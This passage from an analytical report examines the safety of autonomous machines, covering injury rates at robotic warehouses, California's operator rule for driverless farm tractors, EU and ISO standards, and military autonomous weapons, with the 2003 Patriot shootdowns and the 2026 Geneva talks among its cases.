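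Whether total injuries rise depends on the initial mix of severe and non-severe injuries. If a warehouse without robots has five of each a year, then by the study's percentages it would have three severe and about nine non-severe injuries with robots, and the total would rise by 18%. If it starts with eight severe and two non-severe, the total would fall from ten to just over eight. The total would stay the same if the warehouse started with roughly one non-severe injury for every two severe ones.

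Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace of work. Robots take over the long walks and much of the heavy lifting, so the remaining workers stand at a station and repeat a few movements. Carrier Management (2020) reported that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour at traditional sites and as many as 400 at robotic sites. The rise in non-severe injuries was sharpest around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when demand peaks. In online posts the researchers analysed, workers at robotic sites called the job less exhausting but described much higher targets, sometimes two to three times as high.

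If a worker handles three times as many items an hour and has 77% more minor injuries, the number of minor injuries per item falls by about 40%. A company that measures safety per parcel would record an improvement even though each worker's risk per hour went up. Risk per hour is the better measure of harm here, because people are employed by the hour and the same workers do all the extra picking.

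Amazon has publicly answered similar findings from unions and the US Senate. A union coalition reported 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, a rate 54% higher than at Amazon's other sites, according to OnLabor. Amazon called such findings flawed and outdated. It said that since 2019 its worldwide rate of recorded incidents had fallen by 43% and its rate of injuries that cause missed work by 70%. Retail Brew (2023) reports that Amazon also claimed these two rates were 15% and 18% lower at robotic sites than at others in 2022.

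The union figure seems to contradict the 40% fall in severe injuries, but the conflict may come partly from different definitions. In a document published by the Senate HELP Committee, an injury is serious if the worker missed work or moved to modified duty. Burtch and colleagues would class the modified-duty injuries as non-severe. If the unions used the document's definition, the study's percentages would produce a 54% rise only if about four in five serious injuries at traditional sites led to modified duty. Other differences between the sites probably contributed as well.

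Amazon's objection that the study is old is reasonable, since its data end in 2020 and the company may have changed its practices since then. But Amazon's own figures are weaker evidence than the study. The worldwide declines don't separate robotic sites from others, and the 2022 comparison of two groups of warehouses doesn't adjust for other differences between them.

An internal Amazon study of work pace found that workers who picked more items from robotic storage units were more likely to injure their backs, according to Supply Chain Digest's *Amazon Disputes Latest Report from Senate Saying Its Labor Practices Increase Injuries* (2025). Another, Project Soteria, proposed ways to reduce injuries, but the Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon had adopted them. Amazon answered that its economists had reviewed Soteria and judged it flawed. Because the economists worked for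 Amazon, which the findings embarrassed, their judgment doesn't count for much until outsiders can check it.

The link between pace and strain is therefore plausible and fairly well supported, though nobody has tested it by slowing down some stations and not others. The strain is a side effect of a target that counts only items per hour. Lower targets and rotation between tasks might reduce it, but a fence or a speed limit on the robots would not.

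### Weeds, crops and people in the field

Farm robots also make errors that do little damage, such as missing weeds. In 2016 Ran Lati, Steven Fennimore and colleagues published trials, in broccoli and lettuce, of a camera-guided cultivator with blades designed to weed between the plants in a row. Where weeds were moderately or very dense, it removed 18% to 41% more of them than an ordinary cultivator, without reducing the number of crop plants. Workers still had to pull the weeds it missed, but spent 20% to 45% less time doing so than after ordinary cultivation.

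A grower can also tolerate losing some of the crop. Suppose a field has 60,000 lettuces per hectare, each worth 20 cents, and a weeding robot cuts 1% of them by mistake. The loss is 600 lettuces, or $120 per hectare, which may be much less than the cost of weeding by hand. If a spot sprayer misses a weed, someone can treat it on the next pass. Spraying bare soil by mistake wastes a little herbicide.

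The same cameras may also have to detect people. If a death is valued at $10 million, as in the earlier example of a car's stopping threshold, killing one person is as bad as destroying 50 million lettuces. The weeding blade and the tractor that carries it therefore need very different thresholds, even if they share a detector. The tractor has to avoid a shape that has a 5% chance of being a child, even though the blade can cut a plant with the same chance of being a lettuce.

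Dust and tall crops can hide a worker or child from the detector, and animals can be just as hard to find. A fawn lies still in long grass when a mower approaches, so a detector that relies on movement will miss it. A wide implement can also hit someone who is well clear of the tractor's wheels, because a 12-metre cultivator extends nearly five metres beyond the tractor on each side.

Farmers have long dealt with this by putting a driver on the tractor. California still requires one in most cases.

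### California's operator rule

A state workplace rule from the 1970s requires all self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" when moving under its own power. The rule makes no exception for machines that drive themselves. The state adopted it because tractor rollovers and jumping off moving machines had killed or injured field workers, according to Agri-Pulse. The operator may stand away from the driving seat if the machine goes no faster than 2 mph, the controls are within ten feet and easy to reach, and the operator can see the machine's path and anyone nearby, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports.

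The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes such rules, considered a first petition to change this one in May 2019. Cal/OSHA, which enforces them, found hardly any research on the safety of autonomous farm equipment, and the board denied the petition.

In December 2021 Monarch Tractor, a maker of electric tractors in Livermore, tried again with a petition to California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board. *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* describes the company's offer. Each technology would first run for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator on board. It would then run for another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with nobody on board and a remote operator on site. The tractor would alert the remote operator whenever it detected an obstacle. Any injury, accident or close call would stop the technology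 from advancing. The tractor would also have emergency stop buttons on its sides and rear, and it would have to stop fully before anyone got within seven feet.

The tests were too short to show that incidents are rare. By the rule of three, 500 hours without an incident rule out only rates above one every 167 hours, and 1,000 hours rule out only rates above one every 333 hours. Counting close calls as incidents makes the test stricter because they are more common than injuries, but it also gives the operator a reason not to report them.

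The seven-foot limit requires a tractor to respond to people who are much farther away. At 5 mph, a tractor that reacts in half a second and stops in one more second travels about 2.2 metres. Someone walking towards it covers 2.4 metres in the same time. To stop at least seven feet (2.1 metres) from that person, the tractor has to start responding when they are about 6.7 metres away, which is impossible if they step out of a vine row three metres ahead. The limit also stayed the same whatever implement the tractor was pulling. A fixed limit may be reasonable between rows of vines, but it would not protect someone in the path of a wide cultivator.

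Cal/OSHA concluded in April 2022 that there was too little data to show that an autonomous tractor was as safe as one with a human operator, and recommended denying the petition. The board's staff agreed that the rule might need refining and suggested an advisory committee. The board denied the petition that year, calling new rules premature. It preferred to wait for results from Monarch's temporary experimental variance, a permit to run tractors that the rule would otherwise forbid.

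In an August 2024 memo, Cal/OSHA partly changed its position, stating that growers could use driverless tractors if no workers were in the zone of danger. In effect, this allowed the tractors in empty fields. Three months later, the board ordered its staff to set up the advisory committee and plan how to collect data.

The committee met three times, ending with a session in Salinas in August 2025. It found almost no hard data on injuries from autonomous tractors anywhere, largely because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary ones. Staff then set out four options:

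- Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields where people are working.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
- Make Cal/OSHA approve every self-propelled autonomous machine before sale, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
- Make no new rules for now.

Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025, so the board may never get an answer from the field trial it had been waiting for. At the end of August 2026 the old rule was still in force, and the board had not put autonomous equipment on any agenda that year or given formal notice of a new rule.

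Some growers work within the empty-field exception. At a vineyard near Hopland, six electric robots treat mildew with ultraviolet light at night. Each weighs about 900 pounds, a tenth as much as a tractor with a spray rig, and a person in the field controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner, Angela Godwin, thinks this fits the state's position, because a field with no employees is not a "place of employment" and so falls outside Cal/OSHA's authority. The agency has not confirmed her reading. If she is right, the workplace rule would not protect a child who wandered into the field.

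### Growers and farmworkers

Growers argue that the operator rule keeps people in danger. A tractor driver can die in a rollover or breathe in pesticide while spraying, and a driverless machine removes both risks. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables on the Central Coast, told the board that autonomous tractors had made his farm more productive and his employees' work easier. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called the ban absurd because similar machines already run without riders in the state's parks and along its roadsides. Investors and manufacturers add that a start-up with 18 months of funding can't wait a year or more for a permit, and that Cal/OSHA lacks the staff to approve each machine.

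Labour representatives answer that nobody has shown the machines to be safe around people on foot. A driver who leaves the cab may be safer, but workers picking or pruning in the same field lose someone who was watching for them. Those workers would bear the new risk even though most of the savings would go to the grower. Rob Carrion of the Operating Engineers union wanted information on incidents and near misses before the state decided. Safety experts, including John Shutske, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who studies farm machinery, called for clear boundaries, warnings to workers, recorders that log near misses, and a performance review of any model that will operate near people.

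Both sides describe real risks, but to different people. If accidents to drivers and to workers on foot were counted together, the total could fall while pickers faced more danger, much as Waymo's overall crash rate can be low even if its cars endanger road workers.

The two sides are also deadlocked over evidence. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, said that the unions wanted data from California farms and that "data cannot be collected under existing law". The law does largely prevent companies from collecting data on tractors working unattended among people, but they can apply for variances, though few have. A manufacturer can also keep the driver on board and record each time the software fails to detect a person the driver sees. About 3,000 encounters without a miss would rule out a miss rate above one in 1,000, and a few dozen tractors on busy farms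 could collect that many in a season. The encounters would have to include people who are crouching, in dust or behind tall crops, or the result would apply only to easy cases.

The empty-field rule is a sensible stopgap for large tractors while companies gather such evidence. The case for letting light, slow robots work near people now is stronger. A 900-pound machine at walking pace carries about as much energy as a warehouse robot and can stop nearly as quickly. Its tools still need checking, because the lamps that kill mildew can also injure eyes and skin.

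### ISO 18497 and the EU Machinery Regulation

The international standard ISO 18497 covers the safety of automated farm machinery. California's board staff noted that its 2018 edition gave general principles without specific benchmarks. The 2024 edition replaced it with four parts, which cover machine design and terminology, systems that protect people and obstacles in the machine's path, autonomous operating zones (defined areas where a machine may work by itself), and how to verify and validate these. The standard is voluntary and leaves much of the judgement about risk to the manufacturer.

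The European Union's binding Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 to a wide range of machines, including warehouse and field robots. Under it, an autonomous mobile machine must work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, be able to detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both. This makes the usual practice of warehouses and farms a legal requirement, with detection as the alternative on open ground.

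Where a machine needs a remote human supervisor, the regulation also requires that the supervisor receive enough information to follow its movements and a warning of any dangerous situation that requires intervention. The supervisor may stop or restart the machine, or move it to a safe position, but may not use the supervisory function to drive it through its work. The machine must not run when this function is off. On a farm with a weak mobile signal, this rule could stop a tractor several times a day, though stopping in a ploughed field is rarely dangerous.

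Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep each record for a year. Independent assessors must also examine safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in the field. It fits the fixed networks in most commercial machines less well, so whether they need independent assessment depends largely on how assessors and courts interpret it.

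## Military robots: lethal errors, an adversary and few realistic tests

Unlike a warehouse owner, who can keep people away from a machine, an army sends its machines towards people, some of whom it means to kill. Armed forces readily accept weapons that miss or break down, but tolerate far fewer strikes on their own side or on civilians. The tolerances for these two kinds of error are easy to confuse, because both errors lower a weapon's "accuracy".

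Suppose a $2,000 attack drone destroys its target one time in four, because jamming, weather or a weak battery stops the other three. Each destroyed target costs $8,000 on average, which is cheap for an armoured vehicle, so a commander would buy more drones. If one drone in 200 hit its own side's trench, the cost per destroyed target would hardly change, but soldiers would soon refuse to launch the drones.

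The law of war applies to each attack separately, not to average rates. The attacker must aim at a military target, take feasible precautions, and hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A lawful attack may therefore kill civilians, and no number of lawful attacks excuses an unlawful one. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) quotes the Pentagon's 2012 definition of an "unintended engagement", which similarly includes harm to civilians beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Under this definition, civilian deaths within those limits do not count as a failure of the weapon.

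*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts harm at an unintended time or place as an accident. By this definition, a drone strike that destroys the right tank an hour after a ceasefire is an accident.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks objects on radar, classifies them and guides interceptor missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and almost certainly intercepted them all. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

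The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and by the lack of a friendly identification signal. The Tornado met the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. Those criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq.

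The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Several safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew got no cockpit warning. The battery could not try an unencrypted query because its crew had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wide picture of the airspace. The army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet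 Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

So a person approved the shot, but that person had almost nothing to check the software against except a transponder that did not work.

Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until somebody made its launchers ready. But on 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq. Two accounts of the shootdown differ in important ways.

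Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, blames a false track. In *Patriot Wars*, he writes that radar interference made the software report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Scharre thinks the interceptor may then have locked on to the F/A-18 because the jet happened to be nearby.

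*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) describes Central Command's finding that a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, with no phantom missile involved. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The two reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary does not explain how operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

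The accounts disagree about what the radar had detected and whether anyone intended to fire. But in both, the second battery's report was weaker confirmation than it appeared, because similar radars and software can make the same mistake at the same time.

In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. The missile destroyed the radar but killed nobody.

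The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the 30-day campaign, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that the Patriots engaged. The two wrongful shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements because real targets were so rare. Army investigators called that share unacceptable.

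The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been no airliners or returning fighters. The board recommended more control for operators and safer return routes for aircraft. More control helps only if operators can use it, and an Army general described their job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", conditions that are ideal for automation complacency.

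### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that autonomous weapons carry a different kind of risk from weapons under human control, even if they fail less often. He focuses on how much damage a failing weapon can do before a person regains control.

He compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and has to be launched at a known or likely radar. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have much more time and space to find a wrong target. Someone firing a HARM can also consider whether the particular radar is beside a hospital, while someone launching a Harpy can only judge the area in general.

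A reusable drone with several missiles could do more harm than either. Scharre's reasoning amounts to a product:

*wrong engagements = weapons released × engagements each per hour × hours until recall*

The total cannot exceed the ammunition on board. The numbers in the table are invented and describe the worst case, in which every engagement is wrong. Each armed drone carries four missiles.

| Weapon | Released | Engagements each | Time until recall | Wrong engagements |
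|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | 1 | 1 | Operator sees the result before firing again | 1 |
| Loitering munition | 20 | 1 | No recall possible | 20 |
| Armed drone, radio working | 20 | 2 per hour | 30 minutes | 20 |
| Armed drone, radio jammed | 20 | 2 per hour | 8 hours | 80, when ammunition runs out |

In this example, jamming quadruples the damage without making the targeting software worse. Releasing 200 drones instead of 20 would multiply the damage by ten. Drones that run the same software share its faults, as robotaxis in a fleet do, whereas Scharre notes that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

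People were involved in both Patriot shootdowns and failed to prevent them, but Scharre argues that they at least stopped the errors from multiplying. In training, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft, so he thinks a version that nobody could halt might have destroyed many more. His argument is fair, but putting the launchers on standby was the kind of human intervention he has in mind, and according to Hawley, a misunderstanding about leaving standby then led to a pilot's death.

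In his 2016 paper, Scharre could still write that autonomous weapons generally did not exist. His reasoning still applies because it depends on quantities that commanders can set. They can release fewer weapons, load fewer missiles, shrink the search area, or make each weapon disarm itself after ten minutes. These limits also reduce the weapons' military value, so commanders are tempted to relax them when a battle is going badly.

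### When opposing systems meet

The product above describes one side's weapons. The other side may have autonomous weapons too, and neither side can test how its weapons will interact with the other's, because enemies do not share their software.

Suppose two countries patrol a disputed border with armed drones. One country's drones point a targeting radar at anything within ten kilometres, and the other country's drones fire at anything that targets them this way. Both rules are defensive, but the drones will start shooting the first time they meet. If each side's system answers fire within two seconds, they can exchange 150 shots in the five minutes it takes two officers to reach each other by telephone. The F-16 pilot who fired on his own side's Patriot radar did much the same by hand.

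Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices lost almost a tenth of their value within minutes. Trading programs reacting to one another at least made the fall worse. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when a price drops too fast, but in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". He also warns that an autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis could start a war by attacking a target that would be legitimate only in wartime.

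His best case for human judgement is from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. A program would have done whatever its designers had specified for five missiles.

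There is no well-documented case of autonomous weapons escalating a conflict between themselves, so the argument that they could rests on analogies. People also start wars by mistake, and a machine with nobody aboard can wait for the other side to shoot first without risking a crew. But the software has to be programmed to wait, and a commander who fears losing the drones has a reason to remove that restraint.

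### Testing against an enemy

A robotaxi encounters distribution shift by accident, through weather or geography, but a military robot faces an enemy who causes it on purpose. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), a 1960s Iranian F-5 jet bombed Camp Buehring in Kuwait during the 2026 fighting with Iran by flying too low for the Patriot's radar to detect. That radar works best against ballistic missiles and aircraft at medium and high altitude, so a pilot who knew what the defenders had prepared for could evade it without advanced technology.

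An enemy undermines the usual statistics by selecting the worst conditions, whereas even honest trials sample conditions at random. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials of a drone, and in one of them it mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy launcher because of an unusual radio signal. They might report an error rate of one in 1,000. But an enemy who discovers the signal can broadcast it all day, raising the error rate near the transmitter to almost 100%.

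The enemy can exploit correct behaviour as well. If enemy soldiers learn that a drone never attacks buses, they will travel by bus. The drone's owner must then either let the soldiers pass or change the rule and endanger everyone else who takes a bus. UNIDIR also lists jamming, false signals, hacking and the use of civilians as shields, and notes that circumstances can change after launch. A weapon that searches for two hours may reach a crossroads that was empty when its operator approved the mission but is now full of refugees.

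Combat would provide realistic data, but such data is scarce and governments keep much of it secret. In the 2003 campaign, the Patriot had only nine ballistic missiles to engage. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary on the F/A-18. An ally may never see the data from a friendly-fire incident, although a maker of driverless cars can learn from a rival's published crash report.

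Tests help only if someone acts on the results. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying autonomous weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract, because the design largely determines what an operator can supervise later. That would be the cheapest time to find a fault, but the weapons would still need later tests because the enemy will keep adapting.

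### Recent accidents and autonomous targeting in use

The known accidents with uncrewed military craft are mostly failures of control during trials. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and that a second had run into it and over its deck. A few weeks earlier, another autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Neither accident involved a weapon. Armed forces publish far less about such accidents than robotaxi companies do, so a short list of known cases is poor evidence that accidents are rare.

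Fully crewed ships also make lethal errors. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighters over the Red Sea within about a minute. One hit its target, and the crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. A fair comparison should judge autonomous weapons against crews like this one as well as against ideal operators.

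Much less is certain about autonomous targeting in combat. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. This is weak evidence of autonomy, because a remote pilot may choose a drone's target. Reports about Russia's V2U drone describe what it can do, but not how often it has selected its own targets or how often it was wrong. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in select instances but not on a wide scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Limited use is therefore likely, but the error rate is unknown.

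### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request input from an operator. These limits directly affect the last term of Scharre's product. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against fast attacks. The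 deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

"Appropriate" can cover very different practices, and a developer can avoid the review by classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous. Just Security observed in July 2026 that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The reviews will probably have more to cover. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). On 2 December officials were still setting deadlines for creating it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

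### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International rules on autonomous weapons are further away. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries, restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but they decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

At a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The text does not say whether the instrument will be legally binding. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed at Russia's insistence.

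Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The UN secretary-general wanted a binding agreement, and the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for one within a year. Supporters argue that such weapons will soon be too common to regulate easily.

*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Russia objected to the agenda, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Countries that wanted a treaty softened their demands in the final hours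 because they feared getting nothing.

The case for leaving regulation to each country is that the law of war already covers every attack, and national reviews can change faster than a treaty. But in a national review, the government that wants the weapon also judges whether it is safe enough, usually in secret. And no national rule can deal with two countries' systems provoking each other, because the danger comes from how the systems interact.

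Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as countries did in the Oslo Process to ban cluster munitions. No single state could then block the treaty, but the treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. A narrower agreement between the main military powers, such as one to keep armed autonomous drones away from disputed borders, might reduce the risk of escalation more, even if it did not protect civilians elsewhere.

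### Could autonomy reduce civilian harm?

Some researchers argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians because a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Scharre writes that automation has already reduced civilian casualties "dramatically" through precision-guided weapons.

That example supports the narrower claim that guidance makes a weapon more likely to hit what someone aimed it at, which helps only if the target is right. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where commanders expected a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the weapon's camera began to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer guiding the weapon steered it into an empty field. If nobody had been watching, more precise guidance would not have kept the weapon from hitting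 the church.

Systems that use software to add caution offer better support. The American C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, automatically marks off areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. A person still confirms each target. Scharre thinks the software tracks the aircraft more reliably than people do, while the person is better at noticing something unforeseen. The arrangement works because the software and the person fail in different ways, unlike the checks in the Tornado shootdown.

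Even if autonomous drones made each strike less likely to kill civilians wrongly, the total number of wrongful strikes might not fall. If the drones halved the rate from ten in 1,000 strikes to five, but were so cheap that a force carried out 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000, wrongful strikes would rise from ten to 15. Drone attacks in Ukraine and Sudan have killed many civilians, but in most cases outsiders do not know whether a person chose the target or whether the attacker meant to hit civilians, so these deaths are not evidence against autonomy itself.

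A proper test of the claim that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than human-controlled ones would compare civilian deaths per strike against similar targets in similar places. No armed force has published such a comparison, so the claim remains unproven. It is most plausible where civilians are rare and targets are distinctive, such as under the sea or in defence against incoming rockets. In a town, where a weapon has to tell a fighter from a man carrying a shovel, those who want to remove human control should bear the burden of proof.
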